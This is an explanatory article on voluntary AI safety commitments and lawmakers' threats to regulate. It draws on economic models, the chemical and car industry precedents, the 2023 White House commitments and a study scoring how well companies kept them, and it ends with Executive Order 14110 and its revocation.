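# Voluntary AI safety commitments and lawmakers' threats to regulate if companies do not keep them

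## How voluntary commitments and threats of regulation are meant to work

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take some precaution with its AI systems when no law requires it to make or keep the promise. Since 2023, governments have sought such promises from the companies that build the most advanced AI. Lawmakers have often added a threat of regulation, which is a statement by a lawmaker or minister that law will follow unless the companies act first. Chemical companies and carmakers made similar promises in the 1980s and 1990s, and economists and lawyers had developed theories about such promises well before the first AI commitments.

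### The actors and their promises

The companies are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab knows far more about its models than outsiders do. It also controls the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Labs often promise to protect these weights from theft because anyone who has them can run the model.

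Legislators and ministers who threaten to regulate AI labs vary greatly in their power to follow through. A US senator can write a letter, question executives at a hearing and introduce a bill, but the bill needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. A minister whose party controls parliament can follow through much more easily. In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt them. American states can pass their own AI laws unless the federal government preempts them, meaning that a national law or order prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules.

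Governments have also set up institutes to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) cannot require companies to provide their models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their makers. Some labs have discussed admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to company systems similar to an employee's.

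Many of the companies' promises are about procedure. In pre-release testing, the company or outsiders test a model before the public can use it. When the company releases the model, it reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a model card or system card. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy may cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI.

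These promises come in several legal forms. A government can agree a list of commitments with a group of companies, as the White House did in 2023. All the companies sign the same text, so it has to be acceptable to the least willing of them. Companies can also sign a pledge at an international summit, where the audience is larger but no single government is responsible for following up. A company can write its own policy, which may be far more detailed, but which it can also rewrite. Or it can sign a European-style code of practice, which is one way to show that it meets its legal duties. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet those duties.

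### From a letter to a statute

Threats vary as much as promises do, and they can be ranked by how formal they are. In a letter, a lawmaker asks a company questions and sets a date for the answers, often without mentioning any law. A summons brings executives before a committee or a minister, which takes up their time and causes some embarrassment regardless of what follows. An ultimatum specifies the conduct, the deadline and the consequence. A bill adds a text from which the company's lawyers can begin to work out what compliance would cost. With a delayed-start statute, the legislature has already voted, and only the details, the start date and the chance of repeal remain open. A more formal threat does not necessarily have more influence. A letter from a committee chair who has the votes may worry a company more than a bill with no chance of passing.

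Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, uses ten case studies from different areas of American law and policy to identify what legislative threats have in common. He treats them as a bargain in which lawmakers will enact adverse legislation unless the targets change their conduct and, by implication, will hold off if they do. He counts implicit and anticipatory threats as well as explicit ones, so a company may be responding to a law it foresees before any lawmaker has mentioned it.

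A threat is credible when its targets think lawmakers are likely enough to carry it out that it affects what they do. Halfteck traces credibility to lawmakers' prior commitments, reputation and emotions. Emotions presumably matter because an angry legislator may persist when a calculating one would give up. A lone legislator's threat is hard to carry out because a bill must pass several stages. If it had to clear a committee, two chambers and a president, with an independent 50% chance at each, it would become law one time in sixteen.

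Halfteck thinks the drawbacks of legislative threats outweigh their advantages in every case over the long run. He grants that threats are useful where lawmakers know less than the companies and conduct changes quickly, because they lead companies to reveal information and find their own ways to comply. But a lawmaker who gets results by threat alone needs no majority and faces no veto, and the courts have no statute to review. He proposes instead a statute aimed at outcomes or risks, with deferred implementation and a conditional sunset clause. This would keep some of the pressure of a threat but require a vote.

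### What a company will pay to avoid a law

The economic reasoning comes down to comparing two expected costs. Let m be what the law would cost the company, p0 the chance of the law if the company does nothing, and p1 the chance if it acts. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p0 × m. Acting costs v, the price of the voluntary measures, plus p1 × m, because the law may come anyway. The company accepts the voluntary cost when v + p1 × m is no greater than p0 × m, which rearranges to:

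v ≤ (p0 − p1) × m

Suppose a law would cost a lab $100 million, and the probability of its passing is 0.4 if the lab does nothing (p0) and 0.1 if it adopts voluntary measures (p1). The lab will accept voluntary measures costing up to $30 million. A $20 million testing programme brings its total expected cost to $30 million, compared with $40 million for doing nothing. Now suppose an election or a failed vote lowers p0 to 0.15 while p1 stays the same, even though the technology may be just as dangerous as before. The most the lab will accept falls to $5 million. The expected cost with the programme is still $30 million, but the expected cost of doing nothing is now only $15 million. A lab that has not yet promised the programme will decline to do so, and one that has promised it now has a reason to let it lapse.

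The ceiling depends on the gap between the two probabilities, so a law that is certain to pass whatever the company does (p0 and p1 both equal to 1) induces no voluntary action. Lawmakers who want a voluntary commitment have to convince companies both that they will legislate if companies do not act and that they will refrain if companies do.

The inequality simplifies what economists have modelled. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) studied a regulator and a polluter who bargain under the threat of legislation. They found that with a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but the amount of pollution it removes generally rises with the probability of legislation. If that probability is high enough, the reduction can reach the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. An agreement is therefore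 poor evidence of a strong threat, because a weak threat also produces one, with a smaller reduction in pollution.

The inequality rests on several simplifying assumptions, most of which fail in some cases. It describes one company that knows all three numbers and cares only about average cost. It assumes that spending v brings no other benefit, although customers, staff or investors may reward a cautious lab. It also assumes that v is wasted if the law passes, although a company that already tests its models may find compliance cheaper. Finally, it takes the probabilities as given. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) instead derives both the threatened rule and its chance of adoption within the model. This matters because companies can lobby. If the lab above could cut p0 from 0.4 to 0.15 by spending 10 on lobbying, its expected total cost would be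 25, less than the 30 it faces with the safety programme.

The most important assumption for AI is that the company does what it promised. In practice p1, the lower probability of regulation, depends on what lawmakers believe the company has done. If nobody outside the lab can check, it can announce the programme that costs 20, spend only 2 on it, and still get the lower probability, for an expected total cost of 12.

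### Rivals, minimal compliance and companies that want a law

Lawmakers usually threaten a whole industry, so each company would prefer that the others do what is needed to prevent regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of 100. A regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms do not do so voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts its emissions to 8. If only one does, it has to cut to 6 while the other still emits 10. The profits are as follows, with firm 1's first in each pair.

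| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Firm 1 earns more by staying out if firm 2 takes part (100 against 96), but more by taking part and avoiding the tax if firm 2 stays out (84 against 64). There are therefore two stable outcomes, and in each, one firm does all the pollution control and the other does none. The industry still meets the target, but its total pollution control cost is higher than under the tax. With a tougher target of 12 units, there is another stable outcome, in which neither firm takes part and the tax takes effect.

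Segerson and Miceli had concluded that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson are more optimistic. In their general model, which allows any number of identical firms, a subgroup takes part and the target is still met. Their result depends on the target being for total pollution, so that one firm can cut more to make up for another. AI safety probably does not work this way. A lab that tests its own model twice as thoroughly does not make a competitor's untested model safer, and if caution delays its release, it may also lose customers to that competitor. Free riding is therefore probably a worse problem for labs than for the firms in the table.

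Companies may also do just enough to head off stricter regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a situation in which consumers must bear the cost of campaigning for regulation, and companies can deter them through voluntary restraint. Suppose a law would be worth 25 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10. The public's net gain from campaigning would be 15, so companies that voluntarily offer improvements worth slightly more than 15 can expect it not to campaign. The public is no worse off, because it avoids the cost of campaigning, but it gets protection worth about 15 instead of 25. Maxwell and colleagues also examined data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less.

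Some companies are not threatened by the law because it would bind their rivals. In the inequality, m is a net figure. If compliance would cost a company 100 but the burden on its competitors would bring it business worth 120, then m is −20 and the company should lobby for the bill. More commonly, a company has little to lose from a bill because it already does most of what the bill requires. One motive Innes and Sam (2008) list for voluntary pollution cuts is that a firm that moves early may hope for stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. A lab may therefore support regulation publicly for quite different reasons, and the content of the bill it supports is better evidence of those reasons than the support itself.

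### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Real programmes provide some evidence about these arguments. The best-known test of a voluntary promise without penalties is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created in October 1989. Public opinion had turned against the whole industry over the previous decade, particularly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

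*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the design of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should do but set no performance standards. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large they should be. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled one.

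King and Lenox tested whether membership changed anything by using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because raw tonnage would have been misleading. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each narrow sector and year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A facility improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

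Firms that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that removes fixed differences between firms but relies on the few that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about the claim that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did no measurable good for its members.

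Improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, but almost entirely because of companies outside the programme. Membership may have shielded companies from scrutiny, because outsiders could not easily tell a good member from a bad one and so turned their attention to non-members. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen".

The study's models account for only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Emissions were also only one of the things the codes covered. The industry as a whole did improve, with total toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the decade. But companies that promised to improve, and reported on themselves, did not improve more than companies that promised nothing. The study did not measure the effect of a legislative threat, since nobody had told chemical companies that a particular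 law would follow if the codes failed. Its result is consistent with Maxwell and colleagues' finding that firms cut toxic releases under political pressure, because that kind of pressure falls on members and non-members alike.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical codes with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and on one of those occasions the commission ordered a shutdown. From this, King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who must be independent of the industry and able to find out what individual companies are doing. They add that a lack of public data would make an investigation like theirs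 almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory.

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry replied that it had since replaced its programme's old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

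### The European carmakers' pledge of 1998

European carmakers made a promise that came with a numerical target, a deadline, official monitoring and a written threat to regulate, which Responsible Care had lacked. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), on behalf of eleven companies including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, pledged that new cars sold by its members in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The market average in 1995 was 186 grams.

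The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) sets out the politics. Member governments wanted an average of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and accepted an agreement with the industry as a means of achieving most of that reduction. The European Parliament opposed an agreement in principle and wanted legal limits. The Commission and ACEA put both sides of Halfteck's bargain in writing. At Parliament's request, the Commission declared that it would consider binding legislation if the negotiations failed. ACEA stated that it assumed its pledge, for as long as it was honoured, was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide.

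The Commission made its threat firmer the next year. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), it announced that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. It would judge progress particularly against a range of 165 to 170 grams per kilometre for 2003. The Commission made one exception, for failures caused by factors for which ACEA could not be held accountable. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made matching pledges for 2009.

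The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the final figures in grams per kilometre, adjusted for a change in the test procedure.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers (target 140 in 2008) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese makers (target 140 in 2009) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
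| Korean makers (target 140 in 2009) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA missed its target of 140 grams by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came close, helped in the last year by a recession that changed what people bought. The table also shows why the interim checkpoint was of little use. ACEA was inside the 2003 range by 2000, as a European Parliament summary of the official review notes, so it passed the test that the threat mainly depended on. From 2000 it needed to cut about 3.7 grams a year to reach 140 in time, but over the next six years it cut about 1.6 grams a year. An annual requirement would have exposed the shortfall before it built up.

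The pledge also bound the association as a whole, so a company selling heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to makers of small ones. This is the same free riding as in the two-firm example, on a larger scale. The association's figures do not show how much free riding occurred.

The Commission carried out its threat, but slowly. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the Commission reported in February 2007 that there had been progress towards 140 grams, but concluded that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 by 2012 without further measures. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams for new cars, which applied to 65% of the fleet in 2012 and to all of it only from 2015, and a second target of 95 grams for 2020. The Commission says the fleet as a whole had already met the 2012 step in 2009. The first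 binding limit was therefore weaker than the 120 grams that governments had wanted by 2010 at the latest, and it took full effect seventeen years after the pledge.

That delay was worth money to the industry, but the simple inequality doesn't include it. A company that discounts future costs at 7% a year values a cost of 100 due in ten years at about 51 today. So even when lawmakers are certain to carry out a threat, a delay of ten years can cut its present cost to the company by about half.

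European carmakers cut carbon dioxide emissions by 11.9 grams per kilometre in the two years after 2007, as regulation approached, more than in the previous six years. The campaign group Transport & Environment reports in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that carmakers introduced fuel-saving technologies in 2008 partly because of the coming regulation. It also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide. The Commission adds the financial crisis and the subsidies that several governments paid for scrapping old cars. The faster cuts fit the view that companies respond more to an approaching law than to a voluntary promise backed by a distant threat, but too much else happened in those two years to prove it.

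Segerson's later review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), reports that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. The carmakers' case suggests that even a written threat can be weak if its trigger is soft and its date is far away.

### Questions for the AI cases

The theory and the two older cases point to five questions about any AI safety commitment made with a law in prospect.

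1. Was the promise specific? "Test models before release" leaves a lab to choose the tests, the time and the pass mark, much as the chemical codes left companies to choose their own targets. A specific promise lets an outsider say on a given day that the company has broken it.
2. Could outsiders check it? A system card is the company's account of itself. Tests by AISI or CAISI, or the findings of an embedded evaluator, come from someone else, though it matters whether the company can refuse access or keep the results from the public.
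3. Was the threat credible? The answer turns on who made it, whether that person had the votes or powers to carry it out, how soon, and whether compliance would really have made the law less likely.
4. What did the companies do? The useful comparison is with what they did before the promise, and with companies that made none. Even a change in the right direction may have had another cause, such as demand from customers or a law in some other country.
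5. What did lawmakers enact? A statute may be stricter than the promise it replaces, or it may copy the promise into law, or, like the car regulation, arrive late with a softer number. Where nothing passed, either the promise satisfied lawmakers or the threat was empty, and the first four answers help to tell which.

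## The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and stressed their responsibility to prevent harm from AI. Senators questioned OpenAI's chief executive about regulation the same month. On 21 July Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

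Eight more companies signed the commitments on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and reports that the administration consulted 20 other governments on the commitments. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

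All 16 companies signed essentially the same list of commitments, though they do very different things. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models. Scale AI tests other developers' models, among other services, and Palantir mainly sells software in which customers use models that other companies have trained.

### Regulation was coming either way

The seven companies agreed to a three-page White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the introduction, the administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. By September it was calling the commitments a bridge to government action and had announced that it was preparing an executive order.

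The White House therefore made only half of the bargain that Halfteck describes. It warned that regulation was coming but never offered to hold off if the companies behaved well. The European carmakers had insisted on such an offer in 1998, when their association treated its pledge as a substitute for new rules. In terms of the earlier inequality, the AI companies had little reason to think that signing would make p1 much lower than p0, so the threat alone should not have led them to do much. The threat was also vague, since the text contains no bill, deadline or penalty.

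The companies most likely signed because signing required little of them. A newsletter issue from the following week, *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, judged most of the points so vague that everyone could declare success even if the companies did little that was new. Companies may also have hoped to influence the rules that followed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) confirms that Biden's later executive order built on the commitments. A company that helps shape the first draft of a rule may reduce m, the cost of the rule, even if it cannot make a rule less likely.

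### What the companies promised

The signers "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text includes no end date, review or procedure for leaving. The table summarises the eight commitments and how far an outsider could check each one.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
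| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and independent experts attack major new models to find flaws and dangerous abilities | Partly, if the company or its testers publish details |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing information on risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum for this | Membership yes, but not what members share |
| 3. Security of model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store weights securely | Hardly, without access to the company |
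| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, or add AI to an existing bug bounty | Yes, where the terms are public |
| 5. Labelling AI content | Add watermarks or records of origin to AI-made audio and images, and provide a detection tool | Yes, by testing the products |
| 6. Public reports | Report each significant new model's abilities, limits, proper uses, risks and test results | Yes, though not whether the report is accurate |
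| 7. Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | Barely, because the text sets no standard |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate workers and citizens | Programmes are visible, but the text sets no amount |

The commitments most relevant to catastrophic risk are among the hardest to check. Under the first, testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication (a model making copies of itself), and societal harms such as bias. But the companies did not say how much testing was enough or what result would stop a release. They also promised to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities as far as was responsible,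 which each company would judge for itself.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model already on the market. The July text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each model's release. If it meant the date of release, these commitments would not cover a new model that was the second most powerful in the world.

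The White House changed this wording for the September signers. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the later version covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best model so far. This suits a group with weaker models, because a company's next flagship is covered even if it is less powerful than the industry's best. A smaller or cheaper model is still not covered, however many people use it.

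### The first-year reviews

Journalists made the first attempts to check whether companies had kept the commitments. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers how they had met each one, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises her conclusion as welcome progress with big caveats. Companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear how much of this the commitments had caused. According to Wang and colleagues, she found less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

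Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the labs' safety work, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the commitments explicitly mention it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

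Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said employees had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. If that account is right, OpenAI technically kept its promise to test before release, because the promise didn't specify how long testing should take or what should happen if it went badly.

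Members of the administration, by contrast, were happy with the progress so far, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Amazon's vice president for public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said the commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments. Merve Hickok, a lecturer quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, saw some good practices in how companies handled their own products but far too little on governance and rights.

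Several companies published their own accounts, and some claimed more than their evidence supported. Wang and colleagues rejected two such claims. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, although another commitment already covered public reports. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without specifying that the program covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues thought more highly of a web page on which Anthropic listed its commitments and matched each to actions it had taken, which at least showed readers what Anthropic thought it had promised.

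### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues replaced these impressions with a scoring rubric. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each taken from the wording of the original text. They then scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving one point if a company's public documents showed that it had done what that part of the text required and no points otherwise.

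Wang and colleagues counted only the companies' own disclosures as evidence, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and safety frameworks available by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Two of them scored every indicator independently, and the whole group discussed the disagreements.

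Anthropic's score for the security of model weights shows how this worked. The commitment has three indicators.

1. Does the company protect model weights with cybersecurity measures? Anthropic had described controls that require two people to authorise access, along with secure software development practices, and had stated that their purpose was to protect weights. It received the point.
2. Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, indicated that it did. It received the point.
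3. Does it limit access to weights to staff who need it? The same policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights. It received no point.

Anthropic scored 66.7% on the commitment, with two points out of three. Nobody inspected its systems for any of the indicators, and it lost the remaining point because of a document's wording. Google received a point on the third indicator, although the recorded justification mentions only a general policy of restricting access to necessary personnel. By that standard, Anthropic might have received full marks on the commitment, which would have tied it with OpenAI for first place overall.

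### Large companies scored well, except on security

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
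| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| 5. Labelling AI content | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft received two of the three points each, Google and Amazon received one each, and the others received none. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They gave Palantir zero in the lower figure, but full marks by default in the higher one because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Leaving Palantir out gives an average of about 18%, so the conclusion barely changes.

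The 92% for labelling needs more correction because it includes automatic full marks for eight of the 16 companies, whose flagship models produced neither audio nor images. The other eight still averaged about 84%, the best result for any commitment. *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* had proposed watermarking as the test of the voluntary approach because it was the only promise that outsiders could measure. On this evidence, the companies mostly passed. But six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry group for such labels, which Microsoft had co-founded in 2021, so some of this work predates the promise.

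The automatic points also inflate the scores of weaker companies more than those of stronger ones. Inflection scored 36.7% overall, but 26.9% on the 26 indicators that do not concern labelling. Anthropic's score falls only from 80.0% to 76.9% when the labelling indicators are left out.

On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for covering every risk in the text. Google had tested for many of the risks but had not shown that it examined the effects of tool use. Amazon and Meta had not shown that they tested for tool use or self-replication. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to receive the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models. All 16 companies received a point for joining a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by that institute.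 No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence, which may explain part of its low score. Time is a poor explanation for the gap between the July and September signers, since both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signers' business practices were closer to the commitments from the start.

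They also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier models. Members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The split between members and non-members is nearly the same as the split between July and September signers, because all six members signed in July. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored below the September average, which suggests that the kind of company explains the scores better than the date of signing. Membership itself earned points on two information-sharing indicators, but these could account for at most 6.7 points of the 33.7-point gap between members and non-members.

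### Silence is not the same as inaction

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. They acknowledge that a company may have kept it without publishing anything, and that only the sixth commitment required public reports. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to clients. At least one of them probably used these services to protect its own models, but both scored zero because neither clearly disclosed doing so.

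Companies could also lose points for giving too little detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises but scored zero on red-teaming because it did not describe them fully enough. Wang and colleagues reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it does not show that they protected their model weights badly.

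The method can also be too generous. OpenAI received full marks on red-teaming for its account of testing o1. The rubric excluded press reports and o1 was the model under review, so the press report about the hurried GPT-4o tests could not count against OpenAI. The company also received full marks for its bug bounty, on the grounds that the programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman had said months earlier that it did not. Either the programme's terms changed or the two assessments interpreted them differently. Companies also lost no points for contradictory behaviour. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

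Parts of the rubric are stricter than the commitments. The original text lets a company either set up a bounty for AI flaws or add AI to a bounty it already has. Wang and colleagues score these as separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did one of them, received only 50%. If either option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%. The rubric also has no step for checking whether a company's flagship model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply, so some companies may have lost points on models that their promises did not cover.

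Many of the decisions were close. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Two people deciding by coin flip would agree on about 50%, so this was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments. Lawmakers will have trouble using a breach as the trigger for a law if two careful readers cannot agree on whether a company has kept its promise.

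The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues had one set of scores, for signers only, at one date, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, before and after they joined, because a federal database covered them all. The study's best-supported finding is that more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public still could not tell whether they had kept many of their promises. Neither the White House nor anyone else had the job of checking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, fit each company's role, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing.

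### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies signed, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 without waiting to see whether the companies kept their commitments. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers the president already has. For the part that bound AI companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

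Companies that were training very large models, or planned to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are much less efficient.

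The order converted parts of the first three commitments into a duty to report. This duty was narrower than the commitments in some respects, because it applied only above a threshold and companies reported to the government, not the public. The order also did not require a company to delay a model that had done badly in tests. But it covered every company above the threshold, including those that had not signed the commitments, and officials no longer had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

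Most of the order was addressed to federal agencies. The White House said that by July 2024 they had completed every task due within 270 days. The US AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and the Department of Energy had expanded its facilities for testing them. The reporting duty remained provisional. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office. MLex reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that OpenAI was not meeting its reporting commitments under the order.

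President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

The White House carried out its threat far more quickly than the European Commission did with the carmakers. It could do so because the president could act alone, but his successor could also reverse the decision alone. A company that in 2024 expected a change of president had good reason to treat the burden of the order as temporary. A statute would have been much harder both to pass and to repeal.

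### Where the promises stand now

Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel the commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out. They were public statements, and each company could still keep, renew or abandon its own. Soon afterwards, Amazon said in a statement published by the Brennan Center (2025) that it continued to invest in AI safety "in line with those commitments", and listed red-teaming, industry partnerships and its work on labelling AI content.

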